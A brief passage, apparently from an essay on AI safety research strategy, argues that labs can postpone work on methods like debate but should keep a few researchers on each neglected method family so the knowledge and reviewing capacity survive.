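Concentration on a few method families can also be temporary. Christiano concluded that researchers could have left debate until models were stronger, and ARIA saved £18 million by letting others improve their models. But waiting works only if somebody still knows the method once models are good enough to use it. Keeping a few people on each neglected family would preserve that knowledge and also provide reviewers for papers and grant proposals.
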